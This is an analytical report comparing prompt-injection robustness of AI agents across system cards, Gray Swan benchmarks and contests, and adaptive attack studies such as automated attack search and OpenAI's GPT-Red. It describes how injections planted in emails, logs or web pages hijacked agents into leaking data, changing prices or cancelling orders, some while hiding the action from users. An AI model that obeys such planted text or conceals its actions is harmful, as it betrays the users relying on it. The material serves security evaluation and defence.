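Opus 5 followed in July 2026. This table compares it with Opus 4.8, using figures from Anthropic's card for Opus 5. All results are with extended thinking on.

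| Setting | Model | Successful attempts, no safeguards | Scenarios broken, no safeguards | Successful attempts, with safeguards | Scenarios broken, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding (200 attempts per scenario) | Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 23 of 40 | 2.09% | 15 of 40 |
| Coding (200 attempts per scenario) | Opus 5 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 0.18% | 4 of 40 |
| Computer use (200 attempts per scenario) | Opus 4.8 | 7.14% | 7 of 14 | 5.11% | 8 of 14 |
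| Computer use (200 attempts per scenario) | Opus 5 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 0.25% | 1 of 14 |
| Browser (10 attempts per scenario) | Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 0.08% | 1 of 129 |
| Browser (10 attempts per scenario) | Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |

The safeguards are probes in the coding and computer-use tests, and a stronger combination called auto mode in the browser test.

In coding, the share of attempts that succeeded against Opus 5 was less than a tenth of the share against Opus 4.8, but the number of broken scenarios fell only from 23 to 13. At a lower success rate, an attacker needs more attempts on average to break a scenario, but 200 attempts still give plenty of chances.

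The count of 200 also leaves out a lot of preparation. Gray Swan had trained the attacker on the same 40 scenarios, with earlier models as targets, before using it against Opus 5, so even the first counted attempt benefited from that training.

### Computer use

Attacks on Opus 5 had almost the same success rate per attempt in coding (0.56 percent) and computer use (0.54 percent), but the successes were more concentrated in computer use. About 45 of the 8,000 coding attempts succeeded, spread over 13 scenarios. About 15 of the 2,800 computer use attempts succeeded, all in a single scenario. Each attempt in that scenario had roughly a 7.5 percent chance of success, so an attacker would need about 13 tries on average. None of the 2,600 attempts in the other 13 computer use scenarios succeeded.

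Fourteen scenarios is a very small sample, so it is hard to know how many people's work resembles the weak one. If one in 14 breaks, the share of similar scenarios that would break could plausibly be from well under 1 percent to about a third.

The probes helped much less here than in coding. For Opus 4.8, they reduced the share of successful attempts from 7.14 to 5.11 percent, but the number of scenarios with at least one success rose from seven to eight. Anthropic traced the rise to one scenario that went from no successes in 200 attempts to one, and found no statistically significant change. With so few scenarios, a single success in a previously unbroken one can raise the 200-attempt result by seven percentage points.

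Newer models aren't always more robust. The same attacker broke seven of the 14 scenarios against Opus 4.8 but only one against Opus 4.7. A company that upgraded its agent in May 2026 to make it more capable might also have made it easier to hijack.

### Browsers

Professional red-teamers created attacks for 129 web environments, and Anthropic made 10 attempts in each against Opus 4.8. Without safeguards, 31.5 percent of attempts succeeded, and at least one succeeded in 62.8 percent of environments. With safeguards, the figures were 0.5 percent of attempts and 3.9 percent of environments (five of the 129). Anthropic counted only the injections that the model saw. Otherwise, a model that failed to reach the hostile page would have looked safer than one that browsed well.

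Extended thinking made Opus 4.8 more vulnerable in the browser but less vulnerable in coding. In the browser, 31.5 percent of attempts succeeded with extended thinking, compared with 17.8 percent without it. In coding, 7.03 percent succeeded with it, compared with 17.44 percent without it.

With auto mode on, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of the 129 scenarios, which The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* treats as a possible breakthrough. This result depends on auto mode, which combines the probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions, so an attack has to get past checks on both the model's input and its actions. Without safeguards, attacks succeeded in 11 scenarios with thinking and 15 without it.

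The zero seems to be mostly due to auto mode. Claude Mythos 5 also scored zero with auto mode on, although without safeguards attacks succeeded against it in 71 of the 129 scenarios. Anthropic tested the models in Claude Cowork, which always runs the probes but doesn't always use auto mode. Anthropic left out the probes-only setting because it wanted to compare the model without safeguards to the safest configuration. The published results therefore don't show how well Opus 5 protects a Cowork user who has auto mode off.

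The attacks were also fairly old. Red-teamers had developed them against Opus 4.7, and the two cards give identical results for the unprotected Opus 4.8, so Anthropic almost certainly reused the same set. If so, nobody in this test was trying to find a way around auto mode. Even for attacks of this kind, the true success rate could be as high as about 2.3 percent, by the rule of three, given no breaks in 129 scenarios. Anthropic ran a live bug bounty, in which people attack the models directly for prizes, before releasing Opus 4.8, but the one for Opus 5 was still being set up when its card came out.

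Anthropic points out that its adaptive tests favor the attacker in other ways. Real attackers usually don't know exactly how the victim has set up the agent, and repeated attempts make them more likely to be caught. This is a good reason to doubt that many people could deliver 200 inputs to one victim, but it applies less to attempts made while preparing an attack, which the victim never sees.

### One attempt against fifteen

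All these tests come from Anthropic, which chose the scenarios, the attackers and the settings to report. Some of its choices made its own results worse, such as commissioning the stronger version of Shade. Its competitors publish less. When VentureBeat compared the documents for leading models after the release of Opus 4.8, only Anthropic's showed how success grows with repeated attempts. OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5 against known attacks delivered through connectors, which link a model to outside services. Google published no injection results for its Gemini 3 models, and Meta relied on AgentDojo.

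Gray Swan's benchmarks allow comparisons between developers. The older one, which produced the Opus 4.5 results, had become too easy by May 2026. Its indirect injections succeeded within 100 attempts 9.6 percent of the time against Opus 4.8 with thinking, and 6.0 percent against Opus 4.7. Anthropic explained that the scenarios and attacks were designed with earlier models in mind. Starting with the release of Claude Sonnet 5, it reported Gray Swan's Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark instead.

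Gray Swan built the new benchmark with the British and American government institutes and several AI developers. It has 28 scenarios in which an agent writes code, operates a computer or uses other tools. The planted instructions are meant to cause harm that is hard to undo: leaking private data, destroying files, compromising a system or making payments the user never intended. Contestants supplied the attacks, and after removing duplicates, the testers kept 1,130 that transferred well between models, an average of about 40 per scenario.

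Anthropic's card for Opus 5 gives these results. The last column shows what the 15-attempt figure would be if every scenario were equally hard and attempts were independent.

| Model | Success with 1 attempt | Success within 15 attempts | If all scenarios were alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% | 37.6% |

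Fifteen attempts multiplied the attack success rate by about ten for Opus 5 and by more than six for GPT-5.6 Sol. In CAISI's test of a much weaker model, 25 attempts multiplied it by only 1.4. Single-attempt results therefore understate the risk from a persistent attacker more when the model is strong. The measured rate for GPT-5.6 Sol is well below the figure in the last column, which suggests that its failures are concentrated in a few scenarios. For the two Claude models, the gap is small enough that rounding could explain much of it.

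The lowest rates depend on very few successes. If the testers ran each of the 1,130 stored attacks once, about two succeeded against Opus 5 (0.2 percent) and about six against Opus 4.8 (0.5 percent). That difference could easily be due to luck. About 35 would have succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol (3.1 percent), and luck can't plausibly account for the gap between that and either Opus model.

The share of attacks that succeeded within 15 attempts varied widely among the other models. It was 2.6 percent for Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 5.9 percent for its Sonnet 5, and The Decoder gives 2.8 percent for its Fable 5. Meta's Muse Spark had the lowest rate of the remaining models, at 16.5 percent. The other two versions of GPT-5.6 were considerably easier to hijack than Sol, with rates of 30.4 percent for Terra and 43.9 percent for Luna.

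Gray Swan tested the Claude models without any extra safeguards, but it tested other developers' models through their public services, which may have had filters. This difference should have helped Anthropic's rivals, so it can't explain Anthropic's lead. But the figures may compare Claude models on their own with other developers' filtered products.

Choosing attacks that transfer between models could also have favoured some models. An attack that exploits a quirk of a single model is unlikely to be included, so a model with unusual weaknesses could seem more robust than it is. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score could instead understate its robustness, because it was one of the targets in the competition that supplied the attacks, and people had worked on breaking it directly. Anthropic warns against comparing Gemini's score with the others.

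Anthropic released Opus 5.5 in September 2026. In its summary of the tests, Anthropic reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection evaluation in the model's card, but warns that it is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

Two kinds of test gave different results for Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model released in October. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that it largely matched Anthropic's best models against adaptive attackers in coding and computer use. But it was less resistant than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 on the Gray Swan benchmark, where most of its remaining weakness was in computer use through a graphical interface. A buyer who saw only the adaptive results would think the cheaper model was as safe as the expensive ones.

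### The December 2026 tracker

In December 2026 Gray Swan began publishing its own results for many developers' models. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 17 benchmarks, including indirect prompt injection, and keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them. This should slow the rate at which a fixed attack set becomes outdated but can't prevent it, because attackers will keep inventing methods that the set doesn't contain.

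Google's models had the lowest injection rates. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives 2.3 percent within 15 attacks for Gemini 4 Argon and 2.5 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon, with Anthropic's models close behind. At the other end were two models from Moonshot and Nvidia:

| Model | Developer | Success within 15 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 2.3% |
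| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 2.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 64.7% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Nvidia | 94.3% |

The Kimi figure comes from Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. The tracker's list of changes for 2 December refers to version 2.0 of the injection benchmark, while Anthropic's July card used a version from early 2026. Argon's 2.3 percent and Opus 5's 2.0 percent may therefore come from different attacks, so comparing them doesn't show which model is safer.

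Gray Swan has closer ties to the developers than a government institute would. It has trained attackers for Anthropic's system cards and created 12 of the tracker's benchmarks with Nvidia. The company says it pays for its public evaluations and controls what it publishes. Nvidia's model came last on injection, which is some evidence that the partnership didn't bias the results in Nvidia's favor.

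Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were generally more vulnerable than closed ones. CAISI had already found that models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek were more vulnerable to hijacking than leading American ones. The difference between open and closed models matters because companies that host open models themselves have to add their own safeguards. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder, argues that these companies need to know whether a model behaves reasonably by default. He also warns that attackers now use long passages resembling code, which models treat as genuine instructions.

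Even a single attempt is dangerous for the weakest models. If attempts are independent, an attack success rate of 94.3 percent within 15 attempts against Nemotron implies that a single attempt succeeds at least 17 percent of the time on average. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, the minimum is about 7 percent. Someone who planted one of these attacks on a web page, without ever changing it, could expect to hijack many of the unprotected Nemotron agents that read the page.

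## Public competitions to break AI agents

Gray Swan gets many of its benchmark attacks from public contests, in which anyone can win money by making an AI agent break its rules. Entrants can adapt their attacks to the agent's responses. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* argues that contests are especially useful for models that already resist known attacks. Microsoft ran an early contest against a defended email assistant from December 2024 to February 2025, described in MSRC's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* (2025).

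### The Agent Red Teaming Challenge

A much larger contest ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to break agents built on 22 models, and about 62,000 of them succeeded. The UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers sponsored the contest, which had a prize pool of $171,800.

Gray Swan wrote 44 scenarios, each with an agent, a set of simulated tools, some rules and a harmful goal. In one, the agent was a medical clerk with access to 100 patients' records, and the entrant had to obtain someone else's record. In another, a pharmaceutical sales agent was not supposed to charge more than $35 for a vial of insulin, and the entrant had to make it sell at least 1,250 vials for $350 or more each. Some scenarios required direct attacks through the chat window, and others required indirect injections, such as a malicious entry in a log file that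 the agent had to analyse. Entrants didn't know which model they were attacking. An automated judge scored each entry, and experts at the institute heard appeals.

The contest produced several very different success rates. The table combines figures from *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* and a results post by Gray Swan (2025).

| What the rate is a share of | Result |
|---|---|
| All attempts | 3.5% succeeded |
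| All sessions | 12.7% succeeded |
| Sessions with a direct attack | 5.7% succeeded |
| Sessions with an indirect injection | 27.1% succeeded |
| Scenarios, with one replayed attack | 20% to 60% broken, depending on the model |
| Scenarios, with ten replayed attacks | Nearly 100% broken for most models |
| Scenarios, over the whole contest | 100% broken on every model |

The first figure comes from adding up Gray Swan's totals for each model, which gives 62,137 successes in 1,797,957 attempts, or one in 29. In a talk, *Current State of AI Agent Security* (Zou, 2025), Andy Zou of Gray Swan gives a rate of one in 25, but his rounded totals of 60,000 successes and more than 2 million attempts give at most one in 33. If the session rate covers the same successes, an average session contained three or four attempts.

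The 3.5 percent figure is the one a company should use to estimate how likely the next hostile message is to work. The 12.7 percent figure is closer to the chance that an attacker will succeed before giving up. Neither measures whether a determined group could eventually break the agent, and these entrants broke every model in every scenario.

The success rate per attempt ranged from 1.5 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking to 6.5 percent for Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. On average, entrants needed 68 attempts for each success against Claude and 15 against Llama.

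Indirect injections succeeded almost five times as often as direct attacks. The gap was widest for attacks that tried to make the agent use a tool in a forbidden way, which succeeded in 36.8 percent of indirect sessions and 4.2 percent of direct ones. Direct and indirect attacks had different scenarios, so some of the gap may be due to the indirect attacks having easier goals. But an agent that resists direct attacks from its users may still be much more vulnerable to injections in the documents it reads.

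### Replaying attacks that had already worked

The rates for replayed attacks come from a benchmark that Gray Swan built from successful contest entries and that was later used on Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers removed doubtful entries with a stricter automated judge, kept up to five for each combination of scenario and model, and ran them against 19 models. A single attack from this set broke between 20 and 60 percent of scenarios. In the contest, only 3.5 percent of attempts succeeded; the benchmark rates are far higher because the set excluded failed attempts.

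The result for 100 attacks follows partly from how the collection was put together. The 22 models and 44 scenarios make 968 combinations, so a collection of 4,700 attacks must include nearly the full five for each. Each model in the contest therefore faces about 107 stored attacks per scenario, including about five that have already broken that model in that scenario. Anyone who tries 100 of the 107 is almost certain to use at least one of those five.

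The result for ten attacks is more informative, because ten random picks would include one of the five only 39 percent of the time. Most of the breaks must therefore have come from attacks that people developed against other models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which were not in the contest, were also vulnerable to the collection. Some attacks needed very little adapting. With only the harmful goal changed, one attack worked in 58 percent of scenarios on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33 percent on Llama 3.3 70B.

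An attacker who obtains such a collection benefits from the 1.8 million attempts other people have already made. The attacker might send the victim's agent only one input, which would have a 20 to 60 percent chance of causing a failure if the agent resembles those of early 2025.

### Attacks that users don't notice

Gray Swan's next large contest of this kind, the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, tested only planted instructions. Its results came out in March 2026. Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 and made 271,588 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 of those attempts succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

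An attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and gave the user no sign of it. Dziemian and colleagues required this concealment because users mostly read only the agent's final reply. Users could inspect the record of what the agent did, but these records are long and complicated. In one scenario, the user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and a fake marketing email tells it to mark a message about a contract deadline as read. The attack succeeds only if the assistant does this and then writes a normal-looking summary that leaves out the deadline. In most scenarios, a program checked the agent's actions and a language model judged its final reply.

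Requiring concealment lowers the success rates considerably. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16 percent of attempts and passed the concealment check in about 53 percent of those cases, which gives the reported 8.5 percent. Opus 4.5 passed the check in only 24 percent of the cases where it carried out the harmful action, so its reported rate of 0.5 percent implies that it did so in about 2 percent of attempts. An attacker who wants to delete files or steal a password may not care whether the user finds out afterwards, and for that attacker the success rates are about twice as high for Gemini and four times as high for Opus.

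Attackers hijacked agents that used specialised tools, such as shopping or home-control functions, in 4.8 percent of attempts. The rate was 3.1 percent for agents that operated a computer through its screen and 2.5 percent for coding agents.

### Steady growth from a few busy entrants

For every model, the number of successes rose roughly linearly with the number of attempts. Dziemian (2026) concludes in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* that more effort always produced more breaks. This company post also advertises Gray Swan's security products.

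The straight line differs from the curves for repeated attempts, which flatten as the easy goals run out, because the researchers counted successes differently. Those curves count each goal once, when it first breaks, while the Arena also counted new attacks on scenarios that someone had already broken, so the easy scenarios never ran out. Entrants succeeded in roughly 60 of about 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5, all in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main results. The other 24 scenarios, which never broke, received about 320 attempts each if entrants spread their efforts evenly. By the rule of three, the success rate on each could still be as high as about 1 percent. The straight line is no evidence that more attempts would have broken those 24 scenarios.

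Successes against Gemini 2.5 Pro and a few other models became more frequent between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, possibly because entrants had found a method that worked and were reusing it.

About 50 people accounted for 88 percent of the activity, making almost 4,800 attempts each, compared with about 80 each for everybody else. The top 50 also produced about 88 percent of the successes. If these were the same 50 people, their attempts succeeded no more often than other people's, and they had more successes because they made more attempts. But they may have chosen harder targets. Dziemian and colleagues also found five families of universal attacks, and each of the four most widely applicable came from a single entrant. The largest family worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

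Successes were similarly concentrated in the 2025 challenge, where the top ten entrants, about one in 200 participants, achieved at least 14 percent of them. The top five each finished with exactly 924 distinct breaks, so Gray Swan ranked them by speed. They had probably run out of targets after breaking all 44 scenarios on 21 models, since 21 times 44 is 924.

### Practising on the strongest model

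After the Arena closed, Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks against all 13 models and two others. Of these attacks, 2.5 percent succeeded against Opus 4.5 and 45 percent against Gemini 2.5 Pro, about five times the rate at which attacks on each model had succeeded in the contest. Against Gemini 3 Pro, a newer model that the entrants hadn't attacked, 16 percent succeeded.

How often an attack worked on other models depended strongly on which model it had originally broken. The 44 attacks in the collection that had broken Opus 4.5 succeeded on the other models between 44 and 81 percent of the time, depending on the model. None of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, an open model from Alibaba, worked on Opus 4.5, and only 1 percent worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

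An attacker who practises on an open model, where no provider can see the attempts, is therefore unlikely to develop attacks that work on the most robust closed models. In the contest, practising on Opus 4.5 itself took about 200 attempts per success, and in ordinary use Anthropic could have observed all of them. A successful attack would then have roughly an even chance of working on another company's agent at the first try. However, the sample of 44 is small and came from only 13 scenarios.

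### Whether the results are an upper bound

Dziemian and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to single-turn attacks. Entrants knew the exact action they had to trigger and could read the whole conversation, including which tools the agent had used so far, before writing their injection. A real attacker would usually have to guess what the user had asked for. Gray Swan also asked developers to switch off the filters that some of them normally run alongside their models.

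Other conditions could have made the rates too low. The contest lasted three weeks, and its attackers were humans who got only one turn and had to keep the user from noticing. OpenAI has since trained an automated attacker, GPT-Red, and tested it against GPT-5.1 on a copy of the Arena. The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84 percent of scenarios, compared with 13 percent for human red-teamers. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) adds that GPT-Red had not trained on these scenarios. OpenAI ran the comparison itself, and the percentages don't show how many attempts each side made. Still, a gap this large suggests that a stronger attacker with the same information could exceed the Arena's rates.

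### An email assistant that kept its secret

In February 2026 the programmer Fernando Irarrázaval gave an AI agent called Fiu an email address and invited readers of Hacker News, a technology forum, to make it reveal the contents of a secret file. Fiu ran on Claude Opus 4.6 with about 15 lines of security instructions. Irarrázaval (2026) reports in *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News* that 1,600 people sent it 4,000 emails in three days. Willison (2026) reports in *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* that there were about 6,000 attempts in total and the secret never leaked.

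If attacks had succeeded at the 0.5 percent rate the Arena found for the older Opus 4.5, 6,000 attempts would have produced about 30 leaks. The newer model may well be more robust, but this contest was also much harder for attackers. They sent an average of three emails each, while the busiest entrants in the Arena made thousands of attempts. Most of the attacks Irarrázaval saw were one-off tries. To save money, he had told Fiu not to reply without his approval, so most attackers learned nothing from a failure. He also warned on the contest's website, under the name cucho (2026), that he would limit or ban people who sent automated bulk emails.

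The 6,000 emails were not independent tests either. Fiu kept notes from one email to the next, and after about 500 it noted that it was probably in a security exercise. It also started to skip emails that looked like attacks, and Irarrázaval had to restart it several times, so an unknown number of the 6,000 never got a proper reading. An assistant in normal use has less reason to be suspicious, and it can't dismiss every emailed request, because some are part of its job.

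Most importantly, the contest tested a single scenario with a single goal. Even against Opus 4.5, no attack succeeded in 24 of the Arena's 37 scenarios, so it is unsurprising that none succeeded in this one. Opus 4.6 itself did much worse in Anthropic's computer-use tests. The email contest is still good evidence that casual attackers using common tricks will rarely extract a secret from a strong model with clear instructions to protect it. Irarrázaval thinks a patient attacker who exchanged 20 emails with the agent would be more dangerous than one who sent 20 variations at once. Willison takes the result as a sign that developers' training is working, but still advises against using such agents where an injection could cause irreversible damage.

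### Easy and hard tasks at HackerOne

Success rates varied widely with the difficulty of the target in a September 2025 contest. HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for companies, and Hack The Box, a training platform for hackers, set 11 tasks over ten days. Most required players to extract protected data from a chatbot. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) reports that about 98 percent of active players solved the first task and 34 percent solved the last, in which they had to get around an assistant's access controls and obtain private performance reviews.

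The 98 percent figure was almost bound to be high, because players counted as active only if they had solved at least one task, and the first task was the easiest. Of all 504 people who registered, some of whom presumably never tried, 42 percent solved the first task and 15 percent solved the last. The fairest figure for the last task is probably the success rate among active players who started it, which was 74 out of 170, or 44 percent.

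Bozdemir and colleagues conclude that layered defences still frustrate skilled attackers. The defences did frustrate most individual attackers, but 74 people got past them, and a company with a valuable secret has to worry about the best attackers. Skilled players were also quick, taking a median of about 19 minutes from opening a first task to solving one.

Players started tasks 2,116 times and produced 1,772 solutions, a success rate of 84 percent. This rate isn't comparable with the 3.5 percent per attempt in the Agent Red Teaming Challenge, because players could send any number of messages after starting a task. The organisers didn't publish how many messages players sent.

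### How contest rules affect the counts

Prizes influence which targets people attack and when they stop. The 2025 challenge paid for the number of distinct breaks, for speed and for being the first to break a combination of model and scenario. Entrants could therefore gain by reusing a working attack on the other 21 models, which added easy successes to the total. The challenge's paper warns that the success rate for OpenAI's o3 may be too high because the model was added late, when entrants presumably already had proven attacks. In both Gray Swan contests, people could also leave a hard scenario for an easier one. A thief who wants a particular company's data doesn't have that option, and might need far more attempts than the average suggests.

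The prize pools came to less than $3 per success in the 2025 challenge, where only 161 people won anything, and less than $5 per success in the Arena. Criminals with more to gain might try harder than most entrants did.

Attackers in most contests get far more help from immediate feedback than they would when attacking a stranger's email assistant. Real attackers can realistically get such feedback while practicing on their own accounts, but not on inputs they send to the victim.

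Simulated tools make thousands of attempts possible without harming anyone, but they also remove obstacles. Nobody in the Arena lost an account for suspicious behaviour, whereas Irarrázaval's agent used a real Gmail account, which Google suspended for three days after the flood of emails and rapid automated requests. Simulation may also make agents easier to fool. The Arena's coding scenarios, which used real records of coding agents at work, had the lowest attack success rate of the three settings. Dziemian and colleagues suspect that this realism partly explains the lower rate, since the material may resemble what the models saw in safety training. If so, the rates for the other two settings are somewhat too high.

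Gray Swan relaunched its contest platform in October 2026 with a new competition, Indirect Prompt Injection Black. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that the competition offered $300,000 in prizes and released new scenarios weekly until 2 November. No results appear to have been published by 4 December.

Its success rates will be hard to compare with the Arena's. Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that the public contests use versions of models with guardrails. If he means that the developers' filters are on, the rates could fall even if the models themselves are no better. The pool of attackers has also changed. Fredrikson recalls that in the first contest, in 2024, clever entrants could usually break even the best-protected chatbots within about a day, and the top performer was a lawyer from Melbourne. Setting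 up an attack on an agent takes more technical skill, and he says fewer people are now both able and willing to do it. Fewer successes could therefore reflect stronger models or a shortage of capable attackers.

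## Attackers that adapt, and conversations of several turns

A program that writes its own attacks could make up for a shortage of skilled people. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) describes a method in which one language model attacks another, using the target's replies to write its next attempt. A very different method from 2023 calculates which tokens to swap in a meaningless string of 20 tokens. It takes 256,000 queries, in 500 rounds of 512, according to *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025).

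In 2024 Russinovich and colleagues described gradual escalation, in which the attacker leads a model over several turns from harmless questions to one it would have refused at the start. Nasr and colleagues have since broken most of the defences they tested by refining their attacks. Researchers still disagree about whether a conversation of several turns achieves anything that the same number of separate attempts would not.

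### Twelve defences before and after adaptation

Nasr and colleagues, who include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. When the team adapted its attacks to each defence, the success rate rose above 90 percent against most of the defences.

Three of the defences add text to the prompt, for instance by repeating the user's request after any untrusted content so that the model keeps following it. Three train the model on examples of attacks, and four are filters, which use a separate detector to spot attacks. The remaining two rely on a secret. One of these, Data Sentinel, instructs a model to repeat a hidden key while it reads the suspect text, and treats the text as hostile if the model doesn't repeat the key.

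All the team's attacks repeat the same cycle of proposing inputs, scoring the results and using the best to write more. For agents, the team ran an automated search in the simulated workplaces of AgentDojo. One language model wrote the inputs and another rated how close each came to succeeding, on a scale from 1 to 10, with a limit of 800 queries per search. For most of the other defences, the team used reinforcement learning, which updates the attacking model itself so that it improves over many sessions. People also attacked the agents, in a contest with more than 500 entrants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes.

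The table shows the search results for two models. The fixed attack is a single template that comes with AgentDojo. The medians are for the number of queries up to the first success, and they exclude searches that never succeeded.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro: fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro: search | Gemini 2.5 Pro: median queries | GPT-5 Mini: search | GPT-5 Mini: median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
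| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 75% | 58 |
| Spotlighting (prompt) | 28% | 99% | 14 | 47% | 73.5 |
| Prompt Sandwiching (prompt) | 21% | 95% | 14 | 69% | 38 |
| Protect AI (filter) | 15% | 90% | 30 | 81% | 81 |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 46 | 49% | 82 |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% | 94% | 21 | 75% | 45 |
| Model Armor (filter) | 28% | 90% | 22 | 56% | 76 |
| MELON (secret) | 0% | 89% | 20 | 71% | 110 |

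The fixed attack never worked against GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence, but the search succeeded in three-quarters of the undefended cases, half of them within 58 queries. A tester who relied on the fixed attack would have wrongly thought the model immune.

On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the two prompt defences raised the median by one query. PIGuard was the most resistant defence on that model, but the agent completed only 39 percent of its ordinary tasks with the filter on, compared with 74 percent without it. Knowing how a defence works also helped the attacker. Against MELON on Llama 3.3 70B, that knowledge raised the search's success rate from 76 to 95 percent.

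The team excluded agents that choose their actions before reading any untrusted text. Attacks on such agents are bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios because planted text can't influence the plan, but these agents can handle only a limited range of tasks.

In these tests, the attacker could see what the agent did after each input and, when attacking a filter, the detector's confidence. Someone attacking a stranger's assistant would rarely see any of this, so the query counts mostly describe attempts made while preparing an attack.

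### How much learning from replies contributes

The jump from 0 to 75 percent on GPT-5 Mini overstates the value of learning, because the fixed attack was one text and the search could try up to 800. To separate the effect of learning from the effect of more attempts, a tester would need to run a search that makes the same number of queries but ignores the replies.

The attacking model seems to have written eight inputs in each round of the search. If so, a median of 13 queries on undefended Gemini means that half of the successful searches finished within two rounds, with feedback from at most one earlier round. In those cases, a capable model could succeed by writing fresh attacks, with little chance to learn from earlier results. On GPT-5 Mini, the median search took about eight rounds, so learning may have mattered more. Most searches stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries, and Nasr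 and colleagues suspect that extra queries would help more in parallel searches than in longer ones.

The clearest case of an attacker learning came from reinforcement learning against the Data Sentinel defence. The attacker began with simple attempts that all failed. Midway through training it found a few that partly worked, and quickly refined them into an attack that exploited details of the defence. More attempts like the early ones would probably have failed too. Against other defences, the same kind of attacker improved gradually.

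People did better than the search as a group but not clearly better as individuals. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both attacked, while a single run of the search succeeded in 69 percent. Only three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75 percent, slightly more than the search, and the other two did worse.

The contest's success rates per attempt are a poor measure of how well the defences worked. Attempts against Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 23.8 percent of the time with the PromptGuard filter on and 9.3 percent of the time without it. The filter is unlikely to have made the model easier to attack. More likely, better attackers took on the defended version, or entrants reused attacks they had already perfected. The comparison also covers only one scenario.

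### GPT-Red and OpenAI's injection scores

OpenAI has used reinforcement learning to train attackers against its own products. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes such automated attacks on the company's browser agent. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), a later attacker took as much computing power to train as some of the company's largest post-training runs (the stage that shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned to predict text).

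GPT-Red learned through self-play, in which an attacker and a group of defending models train at the same time. The attacker earns a reward when it causes a genuine failure, and a defender earns one when it resists and still finishes its task. As the defenders improve, the attacker has to find stronger and more varied attacks. Each exercise specifies what the attacker controls, such as part of a web page or the body of an email, and what counts as success.

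By the end of training, GPT-Red could break nearly every model OpenAI set against it, up to and including GPT-5.5. OpenAI compared it with people on a copy of Gray Swan's Arena, and also with an ordinary GPT-5.5 instructed to act as an attacker. In ten data-theft scenarios on a coding agent, GPT-Red succeeded more often than the ordinary GPT-5.5 and used fewer tokens, so the training seems to have added attacking skill beyond general ability.

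The most realistic test involved an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red received a description of the system and practised on a close simulation, where it could watch the agent's tool calls. It then attacked the live agent and achieved all three of its goals: the agent cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, ordered a new item worth more than $100 to sell for 50 cents, and cancelled another customer's order. The test shows that an attack developed in a simulation can work on a system in daily use. OpenAI's post doesn't give the number of practice attempts GPT-Red made or inputs it sent to the live agent.

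OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. The Sol version failed on 0.05 percent of GPT-Red's direct injections, or one in 2,000. One class of direct injection worked more than 95 percent of the time on GPT-5.1 but less than 10 percent of the time on Sol. Indirect injections were about 75 times as likely as direct ones to succeed on Sol. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives average success rates for indirect injections of 3.77 percent on Sol, 3.32 percent on Terra and 2.94 percent on Luna.

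GPT-5.6 had trained on attacks from GPT-Red, the same attacker that later produced its 0.05 percent score on direct injections. That score is therefore good evidence that the model resists GPT-Red, but much weaker evidence that it would resist a new attacker trained to beat it. Anthropic's coding results with Shade are a reason for caution, since they became much worse once Gray Swan trained a stronger version of Shade.

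Gray Swan's benchmark, which uses attacks by humans, also ranks the three GPT-5.6 models in the opposite order, with Sol first and Luna last. A company that used only one of these tests to choose among them could easily pick the wrong model for the attacks it will face.

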